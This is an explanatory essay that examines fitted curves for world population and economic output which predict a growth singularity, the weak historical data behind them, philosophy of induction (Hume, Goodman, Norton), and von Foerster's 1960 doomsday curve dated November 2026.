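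In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population estimates. For Burma, they cited only a 1783 count of houses and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet their estimates start in 400 BCE. They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but printed estimates anyway. They set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. About 35% of countries in their data have exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

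McEvedy and Jones openly acknowledged that where they had no counts, they often estimated a country's population by judging what kind of economy it had and how many people it could feed. Guinnane objects that it is circular for economists to then use these estimates to measure how well those economies were doing.

World totals would be more reliable than the figures for single countries if the errors were unrelated, because overestimates would partly offset underestimates. But when researchers use the same guess about growth for dozens of countries, a wrong guess makes all those figures too high or all of them too low, so the errors don't cancel.

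Roodman needed income per person to get from population to output, and before 1500 that series rests mainly on figures for four dates. The figure for 10,000 BCE is the assumed $400, and those for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 come from the economist Angus Maddison. Between those dates, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

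The economist Brad DeLong had filled the same gap differently in 1998, by extending a modern relation between income and population growth back into the distant past. His method has income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. When Roodman fitted both series up to 2000, DeLong's figures gave a fairly similar exponent, with a B of 0.52 instead of 0.60, but they moved the median singularity date from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

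### Points that share assumptions

Scholars' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%. Roodman explains that scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades, so this agreement does not independently confirm the estimates.

The population estimate for the year 1 shows how much a single judgement can matter. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000. They defended the lower figure partly because, as Guinnane quotes them, it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Other demographers have put the population in the year 1 about as high as in 1000. The table shows how using a higher estimate for the year 1 would change growth from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and from the year 1 to 1600, with population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 545 million in 1600.

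| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Annual growth, 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 265 million (same as in 1000) | 0.042% | 0.045% |

Population growth doubles from one span to the next if we use the atlas's figure, but hardly changes if we use the higher one. Growth clearly sped up after 1600 with either figure, but whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years depends heavily on a number that McEvedy and Jones chose partly because it fit a curve.

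Shared assumptions also make a fit look more precise than it is. A standard fit treats every point as independent evidence. If 16 early points carry only as much information as four independent ones, the standard error will be half what it should be. Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones, but his rough justification for those weights assumes that the errors in successive figures are independent. To check the early estimates, he raised or lowered them all together, which moved the singularity date by only three or four years. This doesn't test for an error in a single figure, such as the one for the year 1.

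### Fit and simplicity

Even with perfect data, we would still have to choose among curves. Suppose a gardener measures a seedling on five mornings and gets 10, 12, 13, 16 and 17 cm. The best straight line misses these measurements by at most 0.6 cm and predicts 19 cm for the sixth morning. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through every measurement exactly, but it predicts that the seedling will shrink to 5 cm overnight, because it fits the gardener's measurement errors as well as the plant's growth.

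In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how heavily to penalise a model for this. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of it. The model with the lowest score wins. Akaike showed that a model always tends to fit the data used to tune it better than it will fit new data, and that the average difference in ln L is about k. Subtracting k removes the flattery.

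An extra adjustable number is therefore justified only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Hanson's model has four more than Roodman's, so to score equally well it would have to make the same data about 55 times as probable as Roodman's does. With a standard correction for a series of only 35 points, that rises to about 450 times. Christiano, arguing from the number of versions of each model, set a much higher threshold of 10,000 times. We can't tell from the published fits whether Hanson's model meets any of these thresholds, because Hanson and Roodman used different data and measured error in different ways.

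In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories even if nobody knows that nature is simple. They argued that complicated models pick up more noise and so tend to predict worse. On this reading, Akaike's criterion estimates how accurately a model will predict new data, not how likely the model is to be true. When data are scarce, a simple model known to be false can be the better choice.

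However, Akaike's result assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old. A newly discovered tax roll from 1150 would fit that assumption, but world output in 2040 would not if the demographic transition has changed how economies grow. A good score is therefore a reason to trust a curve to fill gaps in the record, but it doesn't show whether the same pattern will continue, which is the question raised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about projecting regularities.

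### The dispute over Kremer's regression

In Kremer's regression, population growth rises by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. Garfinkel objected that this shows only that population growth has increased over time, which was already known. If growth had jumped once or twice for reasons unrelated to population size, population and its growth rate would still both be higher at the end than at the beginning, and the regression would still have a positive slope.

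Roodman replied that a growth model consists of a curve and an account of the errors around it. Without an account of the errors, any curve fits, because whatever it misses can be counted as error. Roodman illustrated this with the profile of the Manhattan skyline. Kremer had assumed that the errors were independent of one another and equally spread, and had checked whether they were. The check matters because a wrong curve usually leaves a pattern in the errors. For example, if a curve levels off in 1950 while the population keeps climbing, its predictions will be too low in every later decade.

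Roodman is right that such a check gives the regression more content than Garfinkel allowed. But he also found that Kremer's method ignores how shocks such as plagues feed into later growth. He generated artificial histories with a known B and tried to recover it by both Kremer's method and his own. The estimates from Kremer's method were scattered almost three times as widely as those from Roodman's. On the real population figures, one of Kremer's estimates of B was 1.03, and Roodman's was about half that.

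Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, but Roodman replied that the relevant question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity. In his framework, a formal test firmly rejects exponential growth over the whole record.

A fitted curve gives a singularity date only if its exponent, B, is positive, and the evidence for that depends on which centuries are in the data. When Garfinkel ran a similar regression on population figures up to 1700, the plausible range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. The clear evidence that B is positive therefore comes largely from the last three centuries. Few people in this debate think growth was exponential throughout, and rejecting a constant growth rate does not rule out the serious rivals, which are models in which growth changed pace a few times.

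Christiano thought that Garfinkel should have compared long spans of time instead. If output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up before the Industrial Revolution. But he also calculated that if output had only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same pace would give about a hundredfold increase over those 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. His argument therefore also depends on the output estimate for the year 1.

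Roodman himself conceded that the data are so poor that elaborate statistics may offer little more insight than an informal argument.

### Fitting the curve before each date

Roodman's model does specify its errors, so it can be tested. For 1820, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and then simulated many paths for the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He did the same for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data.

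If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for 1870 already included the rapid growth up to 1820. Under the model, the chance of three such results in a row somewhere among 14 dates is about 1 in 90. The four results since 1990 are all low. In the technical paper, Roodman dates the start of the low results to 1960.

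Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than you would expect from earlier history. This counts against a single equation with fixed parameters and random shocks having produced the whole record. The Industrial Revolution looks too large to be ordinary noise around a smooth curve.

The test shows that the model predicted growth that was too slow for the nineteenth century and too fast for the twentieth. It doesn't show that growth never accelerated, or that B is zero. A constant growth rate fitted to the years before 1700 would have missed the nineteenth century by even more.

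The recent misses matter more for dating a singularity, because any projection starts from the present. They have already moved the median singularity year from 2031, when Roodman fitted his preferred series only up to 2000, to 2047, when he used data up to 2019.

A second set of checks supports the same conclusion. Roodman tested whether the observations fall randomly within the ranges the fitted model predicts. The fits that use annual data after 1950 fail. The preferred fit, which uses one figure per decade, passes a test of whether the observations are spread evenly across those ranges, but he suspects this is only because it has so few points. The observations still climb within their predicted ranges through the nineteenth century and sink after 1960, the kind of pattern he had said a wrong curve would leave.

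### Refits that divide the record into phases

Several researchers, most of them physicists, have since refitted the long-run record and allowed the equation to change over time. The most careful of these studies, Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), uses population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023.

Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, at a pace that doubled the population every 1,900 years or so. Growth then slowly picked up. One equation covers both stages:

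population growth rate = 1/T + N/C,

where N is population and T and C are constants. The first term is a fixed rate of 0.036% a year, and the second rises with population. While the population is small, only the first term matters and growth is nearly exponential. On the fitted curve, the second term overtakes the first in 1191. This is Roodman's equation with B set to 1 and a small steady gain in place of the steady losses.

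The curve's constants change around 1693. Before then, each extra billion people would have added about 0.09 percentage points to annual growth, compared with about 0.38 afterwards. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Had the older curve continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number, and the singularity would fall in 3130. The same kind of equation fitted from 1700 onwards puts it in 2030, 1,100 years earlier.

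Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find more phases, with exponential and hyperbolic growth alternating from the early Neolithic onwards. They date the last hyperbolic phase from about 1680 to 1966. Extrapolated, it reaches a singularity in 2026, but growth has slowed since 1966.

Yakovenko finds exponential growth in the earliest period, between 10,000 and 5500 BCE, while Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find hyperbolic growth. Neither finding is very reliable. Yakovenko's early figures come from HYDE, a Dutch database that draws on McEvedy and Jones. Roodman avoided HYDE's population series because much of it appears to be interpolation, which adds no information. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues pooled estimates from many sources, removed the ones that looked badly wrong and smoothed the rest into 206 points. Smoothing makes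 each point depend on its neighbours, so the points contain far less information than 206 independent observations would, and the shape of the early curve may partly reflect the smoothing.

The break around 1700 has better support because it also appears in output. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, looks for the level of world output above which the figures follow a power law, and finds it at the 1700 level. But Maddison's early estimates of world output exist only for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, so a method like this could place the break at few other dates. Something did change between about 1600 and 1820, but the data can't be used to date the change much more precisely.

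A single equation can still describe all the phases if one of its parameters changes over time. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) gives the growth rate as e^(Ky)/τ, where y is population, τ sets the time scale and K determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. If K can vary, the equation can match every phase of the past 12,000 years, much as the gardener's wiggly curve matched the seedling. Each change in K adds another adjustable number, which Akaike's criterion would penalize.

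The forecasts depend on which K continues. Population could become infinite as early as 2053 with the positive K that fits growth before about 1970, but it never does with the negative K that has fitted growth since then. Zaccone and Trachenko also consider a crisis that leaves the Earth able to support only 2 billion people, in which case the population halves by 2064.

A good fit wouldn't identify the cause of growth either. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a hyperbolic curve for both population and output from a model of combinations and interactions, without Kremer's assumption that farmers work limited land.

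### Why different curves share a date

Despite their disagreements about the past, several of these fits put the singularity within a few decades of one another.

| Fit | Period behind the date | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko, population | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, population | from 1700 | 2030 |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, population | 1680 to 1966 | 2026 |
| Zaccone and Trachenko, population | up to about 1970 | 2053 at the earliest |
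| Roodman, output | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, population | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

Two population figures and the assumption of hyperbolic growth are enough to produce a date between 2026 and 2053, so the cluster of estimates in that range may not show that several methods confirm one result. In hyperbolic growth, 1 divided by the population falls in a straight line. The population was about 1 billion in 1820 and 3 billion in 1960, so this quantity, measured in billions, fell from 1 to a third in 140 years. At that rate it would reach zero after another 70 years, in 2030.

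Two numbers from the industrial era are thus enough to reproduce Yakovenko's date. Researchers can disagree about the previous 11,000 years and still agree on the date, because those years hardly affect it. They agree because they use the same recent data and similar curves, so their agreement adds very little evidence that a law of growth has held since the Neolithic.

Even the recent data allow some latitude. Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population figures up to 2000. As Yakovenko reports, a small change in the exponent gave a decent fit each time:

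| Assumed singularity date | Fitted power of the time remaining | Equivalent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 0.88 |

Yakovenko settles on 2030 partly because of an assumption about how growth ends. His final curve replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year, followed by a decline. If the curve has that shape, the later dates can't match the figures since 2000. A different assumption about how growth ends could favour a different date.

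The population studies that give dates near 2030 also find that growth has already left the curve, in about 1966 according to Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues and around 2000 according to Yakovenko. Their singularity dates describe where an earlier phase was heading. Roodman fits a single curve to population with no such break, so the slowdown moves his date to 2175. Treating the slowdown as a run of bad luck on the old curve, rather than as a new phase, makes the date about 145 years later.

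## Which past regularities may be projected forward

Even if historians settled every dispute about the ancient figures and Roodman's curve passed through all of them exactly, we would know only how growth had risen with output from 10,000 BCE until now. Dating a singularity also requires assuming that growth will keep rising in the same way. A perfect fit can't justify that assumption, and neither can Akaike's criterion, whose derivation assumes that new data come from the same process as the old.

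### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739, and more briefly in 1748, what justifies drawing conclusions about things we haven't observed from things we have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of expecting the next slice of bread to nourish us because bread has done so until now. Logic alone can't justify this expectation, because there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. Experience can't justify it either, because the fact that the future has resembled the past until now is only relevant if it will go on doing so, which is what we were trying to show.

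Hume's problem of induction is that the past can't prove anything about the future. This is no special reason to distrust a forecast of accelerating growth, because it applies just as much to a forecast of steady 2% growth or to the expectation that the sun will rise.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which patterns we should extend. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If the date is 1 January 2050, every emerald examined so far is also grue. Extending the pattern "emeralds are green" leads us to expect green emeralds from a mine that opens in 2051, but extending "emeralds are grue" leads us to expect blue ones. Both patterns fit the evidence perfectly, so assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't tell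 us which one to extend unless we also specify in which respect.

Goodman had an answer to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if first examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise".

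Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have made countless predictions using the word "green" and almost none using "grue", so when the two conflict, we should extend the pattern that uses the established word. The main criticism is that this rule depends on our habits of speech rather than on facts about emeralds. If our ancestors had talked about grue things instead, following Goodman's rule would lead us to expect blue emeralds, although the stones would be no different.

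Economists have for decades projected steady percentage growth, and they rarely use figures from before 1900, so steady growth is much better entrenched as a projection than accelerating growth. But this reflects how economists have worked and is hardly evidence about how the economy will grow.

### Three growth rules that once agreed

The historical record also fits several growth rules with different implications for the future:

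- The output rule: growth rises with output.
- The population rule: growth rises with population.
- The family rule: growth rises with population, but only while higher incomes lead to larger families.

For most of history these rules were almost impossible to tell apart, because extra output went mainly into feeding extra people. The table compares the output and population rules, using for both an exponent of 0.55 and a growth rate of 0.5% in 1820, which is roughly what the fitted curve implies for that year. Using the same exponent is reasonable because Roodman found that the estimates for output and population hardly differ statistically.

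| Year | Population | Output | Growth under the output rule | Growth under the population rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $1.6 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1500 | 420 million | $240 billion | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| 1820 | 1 billion | $741 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $73.6 trillion | 6.3% | 1.5% |

For 1500, the output rule and the population rule give growth rates that differ by 0.04 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the figures. For 2019, the output rule gives a rate four times as high as the population rule does, because output had risen about a hundredfold since 1820 and population less than eightfold. Roodman's full model, which allows for chance, gives about 7%. Actual growth has been about 3%, roughly half the output rule's rate and twice the population rule's.

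The family rule matches the population rule until higher incomes stop leading to larger families, which happened around 1880 in the richer countries. After that, it implies only that growth should stop rising with size. The richest countries fit this well, since their growth in output per person stopped rising around 1900. The world as a whole fits less well. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that GWP growth kept rising until about 1960, when it reached as much as 5%. This may be because poorer countries went through the demographic transition later and were catching up, but a rule with a built-in exception is also easier to reconcile with conflicting data.

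A reader of Davidson's post objected to linking growth with population at all, arguing that the world has about four times as many people as in 1880 but isn't growing four times as fast. Davidson replied that if ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model, a steadily growing population only keeps growth steady. This reply supports the family rule over the population rule.

The rules also give very different forecasts for this century. Under the output rule, Roodman's fitted model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth. Davidson reran the model from more realistic starting growth rates. Starting from 3.5%, the average of the previous 20 years, moved the date to about 2075. Starting from 2%, the recent rate in the richest countries, moved it to 2110 or later. The delay is long because the model's growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Reaching 30% takes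 about two doublings from 7% but nearly four from 2%, and the extra doublings are the slowest.

Under the population rule, if world population rose from 7.7 billion to 10 billion and stayed there, the growth rate would rise by only about 15%, for example from 3% to 3.5%. The rate would become infinite only if population returned to its old accelerating path, which is how Roodman's fit to population produces a date of 2175.

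Under the family rule, growth won't accelerate unless something restores the link between output and the number of people or machines having ideas, and it might well slow down. The United Nations' high projection has the population growing by 0.7% a year in 2100. If the number of researchers eventually grows only as fast as the population, at that rate, then with the settings from the earlier example of Jones's research equation, technology would improve by 0.35% a year and total output would grow by about 1.2% a year.

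Like "grue", the family rule describes one pattern up to a certain point and another afterwards, which may make it look suspicious. But its switch depends on how many children people have, which demographers can measure, rather than on a date. The switch has also already happened, so we can compare the rules with more than a century of later data, whereas we can't yet test "grue" on emeralds from 2051.

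These data still can't rule out every alternative. For example, the hypothesis that growth follows the output rule except during a pause from 1960 to 2050 fits the record about as well as the family rule does. We reject it because we know of nothing in the world economy that would end the pause in 2050, rather than because of its fit.

### Norton's material theory

John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that facts of this kind are what justify any projection. One of his examples compares two inferences:

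- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is safe. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. Norton concludes that there is no universal rule for deciding which patterns to extend. We have to look at the facts about each subject. Even elements have exceptions, such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points.

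In response to Goodman's riddle, the philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that we can project "green" because it picks out a natural kind, a real grouping in nature, while "grue" does not. Norton agrees that the distinction matters but says we have no general test for natural kinds. In practice, scientists look at which terms are central to their current theories.

Norton applies the same reasoning to curves in a later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*. Nineteenth-century astronomers could observe a new comet only while it was near the sun, where a very long ellipse, a parabola and a hyperbola are hard to tell apart. Only a comet on an ellipse will return. Astronomers usually tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, and finally a hyperbola. They chose among these curves, rather than using a simpler straight line, because they knew from the theory of gravity which shapes were possible.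 They started with the parabola because they knew from experience that most comets have very elongated orbits.

For the output rule, the corresponding facts would concern how output produces growth. Extra output would have to support more people, or something else that can have ideas. Ideas must not get harder to find too quickly, and scarce resources must not halt the process first. The first condition held for most of history, but Davidson argues in a study for Open Philanthropy that it stopped holding with the demographic transition.

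Part of the old justification still holds, since anyone can use an idea without using it up, and more researchers would probably still produce more ideas. But the output rule also requires higher output to produce enough extra researchers, and there is no reason to expect that. Davidson takes a similar position without mentioning Norton. By default, he trusts models in which population doesn't depend on output. He would trust Roodman's projections if population began to grow with output again, perhaps because of a major change in behaviour, human cloning or AI as capable as people.

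Norton's theory doesn't automatically support conventional forecasts either. He remarks in passing that a scientist studying growth would first try an exponential curve, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth. That makes sense for bacteria with plenty of food, since each cell divides at the same rate however many others there are, but less sense for people, who copy one another's inventions. An economist who projects steady growth for the rest of the century also needs supporting facts, such as evidence that the number of researchers will keep rising.

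Critics object that Norton only moves Hume's problem, because we learn the supporting facts by induction too. For example, we know that samples of an element are alike only because chemists have tested many of them. This may well be a serious problem for philosophy, but it matters less when choosing between growth forecasts. Statistical agencies count births every year in nearly every country, so the evidence that richer societies have smaller families is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth equation.

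In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), the philosopher Daniel Steel objects instead that the main disputes about induction are over what its standards and aims should be, not over facts. For example, a finance ministry may want forecasts with the smallest average error, while an emergency planner may care more about not missing a rare catastrophe. They could agree on every fact about growth and still disagree about whether to use the curve. But the planner's wish not to miss a catastrophe would not be a reason to expect explosive growth in 2047.

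Norton also holds that a fact can justify an inference even if the scientist doesn't know that fact. So some undiscovered fact might justify extending the growth curve. But until someone discovers it, a forecaster can't distinguish the curve from one that is about to fail.

### Is gross world product more like bismuth or wax?

The quantities in a law must mean much the same thing wherever the law applies. World output in 3000 BCE consisted largely of food, while today it includes surgery, air travel and software. Statisticians use prices to add these together, which is difficult when a product is new. A commenter on Davidson's post asked what the price of an iPhone was in 2000, seven years before it went on sale, and wondered whether accounting for new products better would raise estimates of recent growth enough to fit Roodman's model.

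Davidson doubts that correcting the figures for all periods would raise recent growth relative to earlier growth, because figures for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem as recent ones. Economists have also estimated what people would pay for free services such as email and social media, and Davidson's impression is that the amounts are too small to make much difference.

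Even so, such corrections can be large. Brad DeLong's 1998 estimates of world output included an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Roodman left the correction out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and he couldn't measure by how much. Both choices are defensible, which suggests that the growth of GWP depends partly on accounting decisions.

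Future decisions about what to include in GWP could matter even more. Roodman imagines that AI systems might be doing the economic modelling a century from now and might include the welfare of artificial minds. If those minds greatly outnumbered people, measured GWP could explode because of that choice.

Adding up separate societies causes another problem if growth accelerates as output rises, though not if the growth rate is constant. Suppose two equally large economies have no contact, and each follows the output rule with an exponent of 0.55. Applying the rule to their combined output would give a growth rate 46% higher than either economy's actual rate, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. The rule therefore makes sense only for a group of people who influence one another, for instance by sharing ideas, and the world was not a single group of that kind before 1500.

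Roodman replies that fitting the curve to Eurasia alone gives similar results, because Eurasia was always such a large part of the total. In Kremer's figures for 1500, about 97% of people lived in the Old World. That largely resolves the worry about the Americas, but ideas also spread slowly and unevenly within the Old World.

The choice of quantity can change the result drastically. When Roodman fitted the same equation to income per person from 10,000 BCE onwards, the exponent was 1.7 and the median simulated path exploded by 6600 BCE. He has good reason to prefer total output, since people reinvest output to produce more output, while income per person is an average and not something people invest. Norton would accept this as the right kind of reason because it is based on how economies work.

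Still, output contributes to future growth mainly by funding things such as researchers, schools and machines. A country that spends a billion dollars on laboratories will probably grow faster than one that spends the same amount on banquets, although both add equally to GWP. Future growth therefore depends partly on what makes up GWP. The pressure of a gas also adds up the effects of countless changing parts, but it follows simple laws because it makes almost no difference which molecules hit the walls.

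GWP is therefore more like wax than bismuth. Someone who has melted a few kinds of wax can reasonably expect the next one to melt on a hot stove, but can't predict its melting point to the nearest degree. Similarly, the history of GWP may support a loose expectation that growth can speed up when more people share ideas, but not an exact exponent or date.

### What made tides and planets safe to project

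Defenders of the curve can argue that a growth forecast might work without a theory of what causes growth, since people made good predictions about other things long before they understood the causes. Babylonian astronomers predicted the positions of planets from repeating cycles, and sailors used tide tables before Newton explained tides by gravity.

Repetition makes tide predictions much safer. At many ports the tide comes in roughly every 12 hours and 25 minutes, about 700 times a year. A harbour master with 20 years of records has data on about 14,000 high tides and would have seen a mistaken pattern fail many times. The moon and sun also keep returning to nearly the same positions relative to the Earth, so a prediction for next March mostly involves familiar conditions.

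Norton makes a related point about engineers, who use a chart of past measurements to predict how much pressure water will lose in a pipe. Almost any curve that fits the measurements works if the new pipe is similar to those already tested. Outside that range, curves that fit equally well can give very different predictions. In one simulated example, Norton fitted four polynomials of increasing complexity to the same points. All four matched the points well, but their predictions went wrong as soon as they left the range of the data.

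Knowing the causes then improved tide predictions. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed fitting tide records with cycles derived from the gravity of the moon and sun. The moon's main cycle lasts about 12 hours and 25 minutes and the sun's exactly 12 hours, so they drift in and out of step, producing higher and lower tides over each fortnight. Thomson began with 23 cycles, and the US government now uses a standard set of 37. Norton found no serious attempt in the past century and a half to fit tides with general-purpose waves chosen without regard to what causes the tides.

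Astronomers were also cautious about orbits that merely fitted past observations. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, John Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. The inference that had worked for Uranus failed for Mercury because no unknown planet was causing the deviation.

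Mercury's orbit differed from astronomers' predictions by 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers took this discrepancy seriously because their predictions were otherwise so accurate. Roodman's curve gives a present growth rate about twice the real one, so it is far too inaccurate to justify extending it without knowing the cause of the pattern it describes.

Tides can be predicted from past records partly because they repeat, and because they don't noticeably affect the moon over the timescales that matter to a sailor. Long-run economic growth has neither property. World output has risen about a hundredfold since 1820 without returning to its starting point, and in most years it reaches a new high. Growth also changes how people live, including how many children they have, which in turn affects later growth.

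World economic growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1900, so a forecaster who expects something similar next year can draw on many years of broadly similar conditions. A forecast of 30% growth has no comparable record to support it, because the world economy has never grown at anything like that rate.

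## The population curve that predicted November 2026

One accelerating curve has already reached its singularity date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to world population that went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, about 8.3 billion people were alive (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Population growth had by then been slowing for more than half a century.

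### Coalitions against nature

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted this for creatures that can't communicate well, but argued that people can and therefore form coalitions. In game theory terms, a crowd of competing players becomes a single player whose opponent is nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards and improves living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with population. The article's evidence was the growth of organised societies, cities and mass communication.

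The growth rate is then

a = a₀ · N^(1/k),

where N is population and a₀ and k are constants. This is the equation g = s · y^B with population in place of output and B equal to 1/k. Solving it gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the year, K is another constant and t₀ is the singularity date, which the article calls "doomsday". In any year, the growth rate is k divided by the number of years left.

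Kremer later reached almost the same equation by assuming that more people have more ideas. His assumptions fix the exponent in advance, whereas von Foerster argued only that growth should rise with population and estimated the exponent from the data. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, credits André de Cailleux with noticing the pattern in 1951, before von Foerster's 1960 paper.

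### Twenty-four estimates and Charlemagne

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit put t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with k at 0.990 and K at 1.79 × 10¹¹. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, growth was almost exactly hyperbolic. That t₀ falls on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday.

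The article claims that, with the equation and the population figures of their time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured against the date from the full fit, so they indicate how well early data agree with later data. No event had yet tested the predictions from either.

The claim also looks doubtful for Charlemagne. Taagepera's averages of later scholars' estimates are 214 million people in the year 1, 198 million in 400 and 235 million in 800. A hyperbola through the first and last of these figures reaches infinity around the year 8900, and one through the last two does so around 2900. The dates for the other two rulers are closer to 2026. Figures for 1500 and 1600 give about 2125, and figures for 1700 and 1800 give about 2008.

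Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the curve into the past. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They treated this as a joke and explained that the equation loses its meaning when people have hardly anyone to communicate with.

### The reception

The article's subtitle says that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. TIME kept the conditions in its report, including the absence of nuclear war, a cooperative world society and unlimited food. Science News left them out of its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). The article gave some grounds for that headline, since it also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years."

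*Science* printed several letters about the equation in 1961, some of them scathing, and von Foerster defended it spiritedly. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that he had written a withering reply to one letter before learning, just before publication, that its author was joking too.

The demographer Ansley Coale objected more seriously. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Coale wrote that most demographers had taken the article for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that births and deaths alone might explain the growth of a fruit-fly population but not a human one, and that a physicist could help Coale with the equations if he was still confused.

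The reply is right that birth and death rates have causes, and that a forecaster who simply extends the rates ignores those causes. But the equation includes only one cause, the number of people, so it can't account for couples starting to want smaller families.

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a further reply from April 1962, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction matters for judging the 1960 article. The 2026 date was clearly wrong as a forecast, even though its stated margin of error runs until 2032. It has never been refuted as a projection, because it was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had before, which did not happen.

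### Ahead of schedule until 1993

For about thirty years the world had more people than the curve implied. In 1975, when the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, the curve gave 3.6 billion people and the world had about 4.1 billion. In 1983 Fowler, in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, was still working out the mathematics of a population whose yearly increase depends on the square of its size, the case k = 1.

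The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby returned to the question in September 1987 with a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) gives the date as 11 July 1987, and the curve doesn't reach 5 billion until late 1989. But the population's lead over the curve had shrunk to about two years, from six years when it reached 4 billion in 1974.

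The table compares the curve with the actual population. The actual figures for 1960, 2000 and 2010 are Taagepera's averages of published estimates, including those of the United Nations.

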